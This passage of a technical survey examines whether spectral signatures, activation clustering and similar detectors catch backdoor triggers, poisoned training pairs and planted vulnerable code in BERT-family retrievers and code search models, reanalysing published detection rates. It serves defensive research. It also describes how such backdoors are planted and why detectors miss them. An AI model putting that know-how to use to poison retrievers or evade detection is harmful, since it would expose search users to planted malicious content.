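$$N=\frac{D-(M-50)}{2}$$

For activation clustering on TriviaQA, $D$ is 32.46 and $M$ is 70.02, so $N$ is 6.22. If all the runs were equally far from 50, 19% of them (6.22 / 32.46) would be below it. Without that assumption, at least 12% (6.22 / 50) must still be below it, because an AUROC can't be more than 50 points below chance.

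| Test | Backdoor and questions | Average distance | Average AUROC | Wrong-way runs if distances are equal | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Untargeted, TriviaQA | 32.46 | 70.02 | 19% | 12% |
| Activation clustering | Targeted, MuSiQue | 35.29 | 68.14 | 24% | 17% |
| Spectral signatures | Targeted, MuSiQue | 40.39 | 82.32 | 10% | 8% |

The spectral test more consistently gave triggered questions the higher scores, but its average AUROC of 82.32 is still well below the 90.39 that its average distance from 50 would imply if it had always done so. Xu and colleagues do not give the average AUROC for either test in the two most favourable results, which are average distances of 46.53 and 41.22 on MuSiQue with the untargeted backdoor. An average distance of 46.53 means that nearly every run separated the groups almost completely, but not that triggered questions always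 had the higher scores.

TopK instability shows that an AUROC's distance from chance can be misleading. With the targeted backdoor, its average AUROC was 16.05, which is 33.95 below chance, and no run was above 50. The backdoored retriever kept returning the same results when a word was added to a triggered question, so triggered questions were more stable than clean ones. A defender who knew this could flag the most stable questions and get an AUROC of 83.95, but one who expected triggered questions to be unstable would do much worse than guessing.

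Activation clustering can reverse its ranking of the questions because it treats the smaller of two clusters as suspicious, and which one is smaller can depend on the sample. If the questions naturally divide 47 to 53 by topic, the 47% side will be the larger one in about a fifth of random samples of 128. The method then treats the other cluster as suspicious, which reverses the ranking even though the embeddings have not changed.

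The spectral test has no such switch, because its score is always the squared distance from the mean along the top direction. It ranks clean questions as more suspicious than triggered ones when the triggered ones lie closer to the mean along that direction. This could happen if the top direction reflects a difference between two large topics and the triggered questions fall between them.

### Fitting to samples without triggered questions

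Because triggered questions are rare, many of the samples used for fitting contain one or none.

| Triggered questions in a sample of 128 | TriviaQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2% |
| One | 39% | 7% |
| Two or more | 27% | 91% |

Both tests may have done better on MuSiQue because triggers are more frequent there, although the questions also differ in other ways. One triggered question in 128 is a share of 0.8%, which is too small to guarantee any influence on the top direction, as the earlier example with unit-length embeddings showed.

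The spectral result on TriviaQA is too high to come only from samples that contained triggered questions. If the test had separated the groups perfectly in every run with at least one triggered question in the sample and scored at random in the rest, the average distance from an AUROC of 50 would have been about 36, including nearly 3 points from chance variation in the random runs. The measured average was 44.29, so the runs fitted only to clean questions must have averaged about 33 or more, equivalent to an AUROC above 83 or below 17.

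The top direction in those runs reflects how clean questions differ from one another, so triggered questions must occupy an unusual position along it. A backdoor that moved them in an unrelated direction would not put them there. BERT-base's vectors have 768 dimensions, so a gap of length 1 in a random direction typically extends only 0.036 along the top direction. If the variance of clean questions along the top direction is 0.05, their standard deviation is 0.22, about six times that distance, and the gap would hardly change the ranking.

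The directions could be related in at least two ways. Clean questions that resemble triggered ones, such as questions about who wrote a book, may partly activate the backdoor, in which case the clean sample would contain a weaker version of the same shift. Alternatively, the top direction may reflect only a difference in subject or wording, since all the triggered questions contain the ordinary word "author". The test might then separate the triggered questions just as well in a retriever without a backdoor.

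Running the same tests on the original E5 would help distinguish these explanations, but Xu and colleagues do not report such a control. They state that their evaluation measures separation between inputs, not whether a retriever has a backdoor.

### Other measurements of triggered texts

No other study appears to have run both tests on triggered queries in a text retriever, but several have examined triggered inputs in related systems.

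*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes the kind of control that is missing for E5, comparing an ordinary BERT model with one that an attacker had trained to give triggered texts a chosen output vector. The table shows average cosine similarities.

| Model | Between clean texts | Between triggered texts | Between clean and triggered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean BERT | 0.638 | 0.652 | 0.971 |
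| Backdoored BERT | 0.688 | 0.991 | 0.084 |

The similarities in the last column must be between each text and its own triggered copy, because an average over all pairs could not exceed both of the other averages. In clean BERT, adding the trigger barely changed a text's vector. In the backdoored model, all triggered texts had nearly the same vector, which was almost perpendicular to the vectors of clean texts.

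If the vectors have length 1, these similarities imply a squared gap between the clean and triggered means of about 1.51 in the backdoored model and at most 0.057 in the clean model. Since each text appears with and without the trigger, differences in topic cannot explain the larger gap. However, a planted output vector is a particularly crude backdoor, and Zhao and colleagues did not train BERT as a retriever.

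The attack on sentence encoders in *Apple of Sodom* is closer, because it uses contrastive training. Chen and colleagues embedded 200 triggered sentences with a clean and a backdoored encoder and plotted the results with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. The two encoders' embeddings formed separate clusters, which shows that the backdoor moved the triggered sentences. But the plot doesn't show whether triggered texts are separate from clean ones within a single encoder, which is the distinction a search service has to make.

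Chen and colleagues also swapped parts of the two models. When they combined the backdoored model's token vectors with the clean model's layers, the embeddings stayed in the clean cluster. The opposite combination put the embeddings in the backdoored cluster. The backdoor was therefore in the layers that combine the tokens, and a defender who checked only the token vectors would have missed it.

Companies that sell embeddings can watermark them by adding a hidden signal to the vectors of texts that contain certain trigger words, which helps the companies recognise a copied model. *WARDEN* (2024), a study of copyright protection, considers how an attacker could remove this watermark. Clustering the embeddings did not isolate the marked texts, so the attack also uses a second encoder to compare each pair of texts within a cluster and looks for pairs whose relationship differs between the two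 encoders. It then estimates the hidden signal from the top principal components of the suspected embeddings. This order fits the variance condition, since the watermark has more influence on the top directions once most unmarked texts have been removed.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) reports recall and a false-positive rate, which Xu and colleagues do not. It studies BLIP, a model that retrieves images from written descriptions. The backdoor is a small piece of code in the model's definition that adds a fixed vector to a middle layer whenever the trigger appears. In one setting, the backdoor raised the share of top-ranked images showing women from 15.2% to 65.1% when the descriptions were of men.

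Their detector examines how a text's representation changes from layer to layer.

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between each layer's representation and the next, which gives 12 numbers per description.
2. Fit an isolation forest to known clean descriptions. This algorithm divides the data at random values and treats a point as unusual if it takes few divisions to separate it from the rest.
3. Use other clean descriptions to set a threshold with a false-positive rate of about 10%.

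The detector caught 92.4% of triggered descriptions with a false-positive rate of 9.93%. It learns only what clean inputs look like, so it works the same way however rare triggers are, and low similarity to clean behaviour always counts as suspicious. But it needs a sample known to be clean, and it may work less well on learned backdoors, which can spread a change over many layers instead of adding it all at one layer.

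Some triggers leave the query's embedding almost unchanged. In *RAGLeak* (2026), the backdoor is in the language model that writes the answer, and the trigger is an emoji added to the question. The average cosine similarity between a question's embeddings with and without the emoji was above 0.998 on all three datasets, and 80.5–86.4% of questions kept the same top three documents. A test of query embeddings therefore has almost nothing to detect in such an attack.

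The strength of a backdoor in the retriever can also depend on its trigger. When Long and colleagues used grammar mistakes as triggers, 20.37% of queries with wrong verb forms retrieved an attacker's passage in the top five, compared with only 2.22% of queries with wrong prepositions. "Author", by contrast, is one exact word with a strong effect. Weaker backdoors probably move queries less. If so, Xu and colleagues' results may overstate how well the tests would work against grammar mistakes.

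### How many alarms would be correct?

A search service also needs to know the precision of its alarms, the fraction that are correct. If $R$ is the recall, $F$ the false-positive rate and ε the share of queries that are triggered, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\varepsilon R}{\varepsilon R+(1-\varepsilon)F}$$

Suppose a test has 80% recall at a 5% false-positive rate. If 3% of 1,000 queries are triggered, as in MuSiQue, the test would flag 24 of the 30 triggered queries and about 49 of the 970 clean ones, so 33% of its alarms would be correct. At TriviaQA's rate of 0.8%, it would flag about 6 of the 8 triggered queries and 50 of the 992 clean ones, and 11% of its alarms would be correct.

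These rates are an optimistic reading of the spectral test's best result. If triggered queries tended to score higher than clean ones in every run on MuSiQue with the untargeted backdoor, the average AUROC was 96.53. Assuming normally distributed scores with equal spread in both groups, that means about 82% recall at a 5% false-positive rate. The targeted backdoor's average AUROC of 82.32 would give only about 37%. These conversions are rough because spectral scores are squared distances and may not be normally distributed.

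| Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 3% share | Precision at a 0.8% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 33% | 11% |
| 37% | 5% | 19% | 6% |
| 80% | 1% | 71% | 39% |
| 92.4%, as in Briglia and colleagues | 9.93% | 22% | 7% |

The false-positive rate has the greatest effect on how often an alarm is correct. Briglia and colleagues' detector has the highest recall in the table, but at both shares its alarms would be correct less often than those of a test with 80% recall and half as many false positives.

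If 0.8% of 100,000 daily queries were triggered, the test with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 5,600 alarms a day, of which 640 would be correct. That may be acceptable if the response is easy, such as repeating the search with a different retriever, but not if someone has to read every flagged query.

The triggered share could also be much lower. "Author" appears in ordinary questions, but users would rarely type "##", so nearly all queries containing "##" might come from the attacker. If one query in 10,000 were triggered, the same test would catch 8 triggered queries a day and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

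For half the alarms to be correct at 80% recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 2.5% if 3% of queries are triggered, and 0.65% if 0.8% are. On a TriviaQA run with about 865 clean questions, a 0.65% rate means five or six false alarms, too few to measure the rate precisely. Showing that a test is accurate enough for rare triggers would therefore take many more clean queries than these detection sets contain.

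## Do poisoned training pairs and planted documents stand apart in BERT-family retrievers?

Published detection rates for poisoned training pairs and planted documents come mostly from code search, where a plain-language query retrieves program code. In three studies of BERT-family models, spectral signatures and activation clustering usually did no better than flagging code at random. In a fourth, activation clustering caught most of the planted code, but the researchers give no false-positive rates, so the result is hard to interpret.

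### How the attacks on code search work

The attacker chooses a word that is common in queries, such as "file", and adds a trigger to the code snippets that answer queries containing it, but not to the queries themselves. The model learns to rank snippets with the trigger higher whenever a query contains the word. The attacker can then add the same trigger to faulty or vulnerable code.

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *You See What I Want You to See*, used a trigger made of a few lines of logging code that do not change what the program does, either fixed or varied at random. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, used a less conspicuous trigger, a short ending added to a function or variable name. In both studies, the attacker could poison every training pair whose query contained the target word, which was about 6% of the data when that word was "file".

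In *BadCS*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2023) built much stronger backdoors through distillation, which trains one model to copy another's outputs. Their backdoored model copied a clean model's similarity scores, except that it was trained to score snippets containing the trigger highest when the query contained the target word. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for planted snippets in the searchable collection rather than for poisoned training data.

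All four studies attacked CodeBERT, a BERT-family model trained on program code and its descriptions. Qi and colleagues also attacked GraphCodeBERT, which adds information about how data moves through a program. Sun and colleagues also attacked CodeT5, which is outside the BERT family.

More importantly, the models may differ in design and training loss. A retriever encodes the query and the code separately, but a search model can also read both as one text and score them jointly, in which case the snippet has no embedding of its own. Neither Wan and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues state which design or loss they used for CodeBERT. Qi and colleagues used separate encoders, but their distillation loss minimises squared differences between similarity scores and is not contrastive. Only Li, Lin and colleagues clearly trained the backdoored retriever with InfoNCE.

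| Study and model | Encoding and loss | Scanned examples and poisoned share | Clustering: recall / false positives | Spectral: recall / false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, CodeBERT | Not stated | Training examples, about 6% | – | 6.1–9.8% / 8.3–8.6% |
| Sun and colleagues, CodeBERT | Not stated | Code snippets, 5.1% or 6.2% | 3.8–32.8% / 7.5–35.5% | 5.3–7.8% / 7.6–9.7% |
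| Sun and colleagues, CodeT5 | Not stated | Code snippets, 5.1% or 6.2% | 11.0–16.2% / 14.6–26.7% | 6.2–8.5% / 7.1–7.6% |
| Qi and colleagues, CodeBERT | Separate, distillation | Not stated, 9.1% | – | 5.5–17.4% / 13.2–14.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, GraphCodeBERT | Separate, distillation | Not stated, 9.1% | – | 7.3–28.9% / 12.1–14.2% |
| Li, Lin and colleagues, CodeBERT | Separate, InfoNCE | Snippets in the collection, 0.2% or 1.4% | 60.7–95.4% / not reported | 2.2–14.9% / not reported |

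The poisoned shares in the last three rows are estimates based on the published percentages.

A test that flags 8% of all snippets at random will catch about 8% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flag about 8% of the clean ones. Recall is therefore informative only when compared with the false-positive rate, and a test for which the two are equal does no better than chance.

### Clustering did worse than chance on training snippets

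Sun and colleagues ran spectral signatures and activation clustering on the representations of code snippets. They compared their renaming attack with Wan and colleagues' attack, which inserts logging code, for two target words and two models. The varied version of the renaming attack gave each snippet one of five endings at random.

| Model | Target word | Trigger | Clustering recall | Clustering false positives | Spectral recall | Spectral false positives |
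|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | file | Logging, fixed | 32.76% | 35.49% | 7.84% | 7.60% |
| CodeBERT | file | Logging, varied | 27.22% | 34.67% | 7.66% | 7.76% |
| CodeBERT | file | Renaming, fixed | 16.61% | 27.43% | 5.25% | 7.67% |
| CodeBERT | file | Renaming, varied | 12.46% | 17.37% | 6.97% | 9.71% |
| CodeBERT | data | Logging, fixed | 7.96% | 9.38% | 6.61% | 7.61% |
| CodeBERT | data | Logging, varied | 7.82% | 9.38% | 6.64% | 7.82% |
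| CodeBERT | data | Renaming, fixed | 3.80% | 7.55% | 5.25% | 7.64% |
| CodeBERT | data | Renaming, varied | 7.25% | 7.48% | 6.28% | 7.63% |
| CodeT5 | file | Logging, fixed | 13.38% | 18.18% | 7.91% | 7.50% |
| CodeT5 | file | Logging, varied | 12.46% | 17.37% | 8.50% | 7.47% |
| CodeT5 | file | Renaming, fixed | 10.99% | 14.57% | 6.86% | 7.62% |
| CodeT5 | file | Renaming, varied | 12.79% | 18.24% | 7.98% | 7.56% |
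| CodeT5 | data | Logging, fixed | 13.52% | 14.57% | 7.14% | 7.58% |
| CodeT5 | data | Logging, varied | 13.66% | 19.64% | 7.41% | 7.57% |
| CodeT5 | data | Renaming, fixed | 16.20% | 26.73% | 6.20% | 7.14% |
| CodeT5 | data | Renaming, varied | 13.59% | 19.62% | 6.62% | 7.12% |

Clustering recall was below the false-positive rate in all 16 settings, so the flagged cluster always contained a smaller share of poison than the data as a whole. The false-positive rate was above 10% in 12 of the settings. The highest recall, 32.76%, came with a false-positive rate of 35.49%. Deleting that cluster would remove more than a third of the clean snippets and raise the poisoned share of the remaining data from 6.2% to 6.4%.

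Topic may explain why the results were consistently below chance. The attacker poisoned only snippets whose queries contained "file" or "data", so the poisoned snippets do related jobs. If k-means splits code by what it does, most of the poisoned snippets will end up in the same cluster, whether or not the model has learned the trigger. In these experiments, that was apparently the cluster the test treated as clean. Running the test on a model without a backdoor would show whether the trigger made any difference, but Sun and colleagues don't report doing this.

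CodeBERT with varied renaming and CodeT5 with varied logging code have the same two clustering rates for "file", 12.46% and 17.37%. Two different models are unlikely to match exactly on both measures, so one pair may be a copying error. Such an error would not change the overall pattern.

People easily found the logging code, which the tests on the model's representations had trouble detecting. Sun and colleagues gave students sets of 100 snippets, 25 of which contained a trigger. Three students who had seen examples of backdoors in text found all 25 snippets with varied logging code, but only 40% of the renamed ones. In the logging set, 96% of the snippets they flagged were poisoned.

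### The spectral test stayed close to chance

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, spectral recall exceeded the false-positive rate in only four of 16 settings, and by at most about one percentage point. Wan and colleagues scored CodeBERT's last hidden states along the top direction and got similar results. Recall was 6.10% and the false-positive rate 8.63% with fixed logging code, compared with 9.76% and 8.32% with varied code.

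One possible reason is that CodeBERT had barely learned the backdoor. Wan and colleagues measured an attack's strength by adding the trigger to snippets that ranked halfway down the results and recording their new positions. With "file" and fixed logging code, the snippets rose only to the top 29% on average, and none reached the top five. In image classifiers, Tran and colleagues found that poison was hardest to detect when the network had learned the backdoor poorly.

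Renaming worked better and lifted snippets to the top 10.4% on average for "file" in CodeBERT. But it barely changed the embeddings in a clean CodeBERT search model. The cosine similarity between a snippet and its renamed version was above 0.99, which means a squared distance below 0.02 for vectors of length 1. At a poisoned share of 6.2%, a shift of this size would add at most 0.0012 to the variance, while the variance along the top direction was at least 0.014 in all the encoders examined earlier. A backdoored model could shift the snippets further, but Sun and colleagues report similarities only for the clean one.

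The spectral test also missed strong backdoors, so a weak backdoor can't be the only reason for a miss. Wan and colleagues attacked a recurrent network, an older type of model that reads text in sequence. For "file", fixed logging code lifted 73.0% of snippets into the top five, and varied code lifted 77.7%. The spectral test caught 26.67% of the poison with fixed code, at a false-positive rate of 4.59%. With varied code, it did worse than chance, catching 3.10% at a false-positive rate of 6.04%. Apparently only the fixed code produced a direction that the test could find.

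Qi and colleagues' backdoors were even stronger. When they added the trigger to snippets that originally ranked 500th, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT ranked between 80.9% and 98.2% of them in the top five. They tied the rare target words "pyx2obj" for Python and "voters" for Java to logging code, other inserted statements or a new function name.

| Language | Trigger | CodeBERT recall | CodeBERT false positives | GraphCodeBERT recall | GraphCodeBERT false positives |
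|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Statement, fixed | 16.77% | 13.27% | 28.85% | 12.07% |
| Python | Statement, varied | 9.39% | 14.01% | 8.72% | 14.08% |
| Python | Function name | 17.44% | 13.21% | 20.13% | 12.94% |
| Java | Statement, fixed | 9.17% | 13.97% | 7.33% | 14.15% |
| Java | Statement, varied | 12.84% | 13.60% | 9.17% | 13.97% |
| Java | Function name | 5.50% | 14.33% | 28.44% | 12.05% |

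Qi and colleagues added poisoned pairs equal to 10% of the original data, so poisoned pairs made up 9.1% of the total. They do not state which examples they scanned, but the percentages fit samples of 1,640 Python examples with 149 poisoned and 1,204 Java examples with 109 poisoned. They also fit a test that flags 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker poisoned, or about 13.6% of each sample. At that rate, random flagging would catch about 13.6% of the poison, give or take 3 percentage points.

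By this standard, the best results for GraphCodeBERT, 28.85% and 28.44%, are clearly better than chance. They are still poor for a defender, because about four in five flagged examples would be clean. CodeBERT's 5.50% is probably worse than chance. Topic is less likely to explain these differences than those in Sun and colleagues' experiments, because Qi and colleagues drew the poisoned queries from several clusters instead of choosing queries that already shared a word.

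Backdoor strength did not predict detection here. The least successful of the 12 backdoors, GraphCodeBERT with the Java function name, had a success rate of 80.9% and the second-highest recall. The pattern Tran and colleagues found in image classifiers therefore may not hold for retrievers.

Qi and colleagues also tried a defence that caught some of the poison the spectral test missed. It masks one token at a time and looks for tokens with an unusually large effect on the representation. In CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, it caught 71–90% of the examples with a changed function name, at false-positive rates below 3%, but none of those with inserted statements. The percentages appear to come from only 10 or 14 poisoned examples per experiment, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, they suggest that a single changed name can strongly affect an example's representation without creating a top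 direction that separates the poisoned examples from the rest.

These tests may also have used an unusually large amount of poison. Qi and colleagues' attack on a recurrent network still succeeded for 99.5% of Python snippets at a poisoning rate of 1% instead of 10%. At 1%, the same gap between clean and poisoned examples would add only about an eighth as much variance as at 10%.

### Planted snippets in a code collection

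Li, Lin and colleagues tested a setup closer to a search service. They fine-tuned CodeBERT on about 412,000 Python pairs, using the same network to encode queries and snippets separately. They then planted vulnerable code with triggers in a collection of about 22,000 snippets and used both tests to look for it.

They report that neither test reliably found any of the attacks when ten snippets were planted, less than 0.05% of the collection, but they give no rates. They then planted more snippets for the two earlier attacks, until those attacks succeeded about as often as their own attack. The percentages are consistent with 45 planted snippets for the target word "given" and 323 for "file" and "get".

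| Target word | Planted snippets | Clustering recall, logging | Clustering recall, renaming | Spectral recall, logging | Spectral recall, renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | 45 | 91.11% | 82.22% | 2.22% | 4.44% |
| file | 323 | 95.36% | 78.02% | 6.81% | 3.72% |
| get | 323 | 60.68% | 71.52% | 14.86% | 6.19% |

Even the low spectral figures are ambiguous without false-positive rates. If the test flagged 15% of the collection, a recall of 14.86% would be no better than chance. But if it flagged 1.5 times as many snippets as were planted, as Tran and colleagues recommend, it would flag only about 2.2% of the collection, and the same recall would be about seven times the chance rate. Even so, 90% of the flagged snippets would be clean.

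### Why the clustering results conflict

Against the renaming attack, activation clustering's recall never exceeded 17% in Sun and colleagues' tests but ranged from 72% to 82% in Li, Lin and colleagues' tests. The gap remained when both used CodeBERT and the target word "file", with recall of 12–17% and 78% respectively. Li, Lin and colleagues' recall was most likely higher because their test flagged a large part of the collection and because the planted code differed from the rest in ways unrelated to the trigger.

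A flagged cluster that contains half of the collection will also contain about half of the planted snippets by chance. The calculation from the earlier section on pooled queries suggests that the flagged cluster was large. For "given", the planted snippets made up about 0.2% of the collection. Even if they were as far from the other snippets as unit-length vectors allow, giving them their own cluster would reduce the variance by only 0.008. Cutting a bell-shaped spread in half along a direction with a variance of 0.014, the lowest estimate for the encoders examined earlier, would reduce it by 0.009. K-means would therefore probably split the collection another way, and the cluster with most of the planted snippets would also contain many clean ones. This assumes that Li, Lin and colleagues scanned the whole collection and that their retriever's embeddings vary about as much as those of the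 other encoders.

Clustering also flagged more than half of the snippets planted in their own attack, even though they describe these snippets as statistically indistinguishable from ordinary code.

A cluster containing half of the collection would explain a recall of about 50%, but not 95%. Most of the planted snippets must have resembled one another, possibly because of where the code came from. Li, Lin and colleagues took the vulnerable code from ReposVul, a dataset of security flaws in open-source projects. The rest came from CodeSearchNet and consisted mainly of short, simple functions. If the vulnerable snippets were generally longer or more complex, k-means could put most of them in the same cluster even without a trigger. Sun and colleagues took their poisoned and clean snippets from the same dataset, so their experiments did not have this difference.

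A researcher could test this explanation by planting the same vulnerable code without triggers and clustering the collection again with a clean retriever. Li, Lin and colleagues ran a similar control for KillBadCode, another detector, which searches for improbable tokens. KillBadCode flagged the same tokens in a collection with no planted code, so some of its apparent detections were accidental. The researchers report no such control for clustering.

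The model's design may also have contributed. If Sun and colleagues' CodeBERT read the query and the code jointly, its last layer may have represented how well the two matched more than the content of the snippet. The trigger could then be less visible than in a retriever that embeds each snippet separately. We can't tell how much this mattered without knowing the design.

The number of poisoned items does not explain the conflict. A larger poisoned share should make detection easier, but Sun and colleagues had lower recall with a larger share (at least 5.1%, compared with at most 1.4%). Planting more snippets gives the attacker more chances, because an attack counts as successful if at least one planted snippet reaches the top ten, but it does not strengthen the backdoor itself.

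### Ordinary questions and passages

None of these four studies used ordinary questions and text passages, as in web search. Xu and colleagues did, but they tested only triggered queries. The closest case with both poisoned training pairs and planted passages is Long and colleagues' grammar-mistake attack, but they ran neither test on it.

The embeddings of planted passages overlapped in length with those of clean passages. The spectral test could still separate them, since it worked on Tran and colleagues' image classifiers despite a similar overlap.

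Long and colleagues' training data would be a good place to try both tests. Both halves of each poisoned pair contain mistakes, so a defender could scan either side, and the poisoned share, 20%, is much larger than in the code search studies. With the illustrative clean variance of 0.05 used earlier, a squared gap of 0.31 between the clean and poisoned means would meet the variance condition. That is about half the squared gap needed at a 9.1% share.

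The trigger would be harder to detect because it includes 27 types of grammar mistake. These might shift embeddings in several directions, as varied logging code may have done in Wan and colleagues' recurrent network. Scoring examples on several singular vectors, as in the tests on CodeBERT in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), might then work better than scoring them on one.

Planted passages would be harder to find than poisoned training pairs. Li, Lin and colleagues could not reliably detect ten poisoned snippets. Long and colleagues planted a thousand times as many passages, but these made up almost the same share of their collection. Both tests depend on that share, so the larger number would not make the passages easier to detect.

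## What do BERT-family encoders trained for other tasks show, and does tuning help?

BERT-family encoders trained for other tasks often separate poisoned examples clearly from clean ones. In text classifiers, a distance test missed few triggered sentences. In a model that summarises code, the spectral test caught more than 99% of some kinds of poisoned code. So text, code and the BERT design can't by themselves explain the low detection rates in code search. In the successful cases, the attacker gave all the poisoned examples the same label or output, which code search attacks don't do. Tuning the settings helps most when poison is rare, but the best settings vary with the attack.

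### Poisoned sentences in BERT classifiers

In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to tell positive film-review sentences from negative ones. When they plotted the last layer's representations, sentences poisoned with a trigger word formed a separate cluster. They based a defence called CUBE on this separation.

1. Train the classifier on the untrusted data and record every example's representation.
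2. Reduce each representation to 10 numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours together.
3. Group the examples with HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that finds dense clusters without a preset number of them.
4. Keep only the largest cluster for each label, and retrain on what remains.

Unlike activation clustering, CUBE doesn't force a clean class into two parts. The defender needs class labels but no estimate of the poisoned share, as long as clean examples form the largest cluster for each label. The table shows attack success with 10% of the data poisoned.

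| Trigger | No defence | After CUBE | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 100.0% | 15.9% | 12.3% |
| Added sentence | 100.0% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence structure | 86.1% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Writing style | 77.3% | 22.4% | 29.0% |

The last column isn't zero because even a clean classifier gets some of these sentences wrong. CUBE came close to that error rate for three of the four triggers. It also worked on triggers that aren't tied to particular words, so it may also work against attacks like Long and colleagues', which use grammar mistakes as triggers.

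CUBE does worse in less favourable conditions. In *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), it hardly reduced attack success when 0.3% or 3% of the examples were poisoned. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) applied it to Vicuna-7B, a language model that writes free-form answers and so has no classes. On one question set, CUBE's silhouette scores were negative, meaning that examples were on average closer to another cluster than to their own.

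### The last layer can hide a backdoor

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, studied triggered sentences that reach a finished classifier, much as triggered queries reach a retriever. They assume that the defender has a small set of clean, labelled sentences. For each layer, they compute the mean $\mathbf{c}_j$ of every class and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from these sentences. The score of a new sentence with representation $\mathbf{r}$ is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean:

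$$M=\min_j\,(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{c}_j)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{c}_j)$$

This distance gives more weight to directions in which clean sentences vary little. A shift of 0.3 adds 9 to the score if the clean variance in that direction is 0.01, but only 1 if it is 0.09. The spectral test uses only the directions in which the data vary most, so it can miss a small but consistent shift that this score would detect.

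The table shows the AUROC in four of BERT's 12 layers for six attacks on the film-review classifier.

| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 54.5 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 99.95 |
| Added sentence | 50.0 | 89.7 | 99.4 | 75.2 |
| RIPPLES, designed to survive fine-tuning | 50.6 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 51.8 |
| Poisoning of every layer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 86.2 |
| Changed vector for the trigger word | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.6 |
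| The same, without the original data | 54.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 78.5 |

Layer 8 separated triggered sentences almost perfectly in all six attacks, while the last layer did so in only one. A classifier's last layer mainly represents the label, which may make triggered sentences look like ordinary members of the target class. A retriever's embeddings usually come from the last layer too, so a defender who tests only those embeddings might miss a backdoor that is visible a few layers earlier.

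The best layer varies, so Chen, Yang and colleagues combine all the layers. Their detector, DAN, puts each layer's distances on a common scale and uses the highest. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the clean validation sentences, DAN missed on average 0.5% of successful triggered inputs for film-review sentences, 3.1% for full reviews and 9.5% for tweets. With only the last layer, it missed 89% of sentences with the added-sentence trigger and all of those with the changed word vector.

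DAN also missed only 0% to 10.2% of triggered inputs when attackers trained the model to keep triggered and clean representations close together. However, it missed 44.9% of inputs with the added-sentence trigger in DeBERTa. Like Briglia and colleagues' detector, it works the same way no matter how rare triggers are. A search service could replace the class means with a single clean mean, but the variety of topics would then make small shifts harder to detect.

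### Scoring on several singular vectors

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, adapted the spectral test to models that read a function's code and predict its name. Their triggers were pieces of dead code, which never runs, either fixed or generated at random. They found that the top singular vector often wasn't enough, and suggest that such triggers change the representation in many directions. Their score combines the projections on the top $k$ vectors:

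$$s_i=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left((\mathbf{r}_i-\bar{\mathbf{r}})^{\top}\mathbf{v}_j\right)^2}$$

With $k=1$, this ranks examples exactly as the original test does. Suppose a clean example has projections of 0.5 and 0.1 on the first two vectors, and a poisoned one has 0.2 and 0.8. The clean example scores higher with one vector, but the poisoned one scores higher with two, at 0.82 to 0.51. Each extra vector also adds more clean variation to the score. If $k$ equals the number of dimensions, the score is the distance from the mean.

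Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used $k=10$ and compared two representations, the encoder output and context vectors, in a recurrent network and in code2seq, which represents code as paths through a syntax tree. The encoder output summarises the whole function. Each word of the predicted name has its own context vector, which is a weighted combination of the encoder's vectors, and a function's score is the highest score among its context vectors. The table gives recall on Java code when every poisoned function had the same false name.

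| Trigger | Poisoned share | Recurrent, encoder output | Recurrent, context vectors | code2seq, encoder output | code2seq, context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 99.6% | 0% | 0% | 64.5% |
| Fixed | 5% | 100% | 100% | 17.6% | 96.9% |
| Varied | 1% | 3.9% | 0% | 0% | 34.2% |
| Varied | 5% | 99.9% | 100% | 6.0% | 96.0% |

They removed 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned, so random removal would have caught 1.5% or 7.5% of the poison. The code2seq encoder outputs the average of all the path vectors, which may dilute a trigger that affects only a few paths. Mean pooling could have the same effect. Scoring each token vector separately and keeping the highest score might therefore reveal triggers that scoring the pooled embedding would miss.

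Detection also worked when the false names differed from one another. Another attack added the word "new" to each poisoned function's correct name. With 10% poisoning, the recurrent network's encoder output still revealed at least 97% of the poisoned functions in Java and Python.

### CodeBERT can separate poisoned code

Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, ran both tests on CodeBERT, the model used in all four code search studies. They added a decoder and trained the model either to summarise Python functions or to name them. All poisoned examples within a task had the same false output. Besides fixed and varied dead-code triggers, they tried an adaptive trigger that renames variables differently in each function. They chose names that push a separate, simpler model towards the false output, so the poisoned functions look more like genuine examples of that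 output.

The table gives recall with 5% poisoning and 7.5% of the data removed. (The printed formula for the detection rate describes precision, but precision could not exceed 66.7% at this removal level, so the figures must be recall.)

| Task | Singular vectors | Fixed | Varied | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1 | 99.3% | 99.7% | 15.4% |
| Summaries | 2 | 99.3% | 99.7% | 2.8% |
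| Summaries | 3 | 99.3% | 99.7% | 2.4% |
| Names | 1 | 86.5% | 42.5% | 41.4% |
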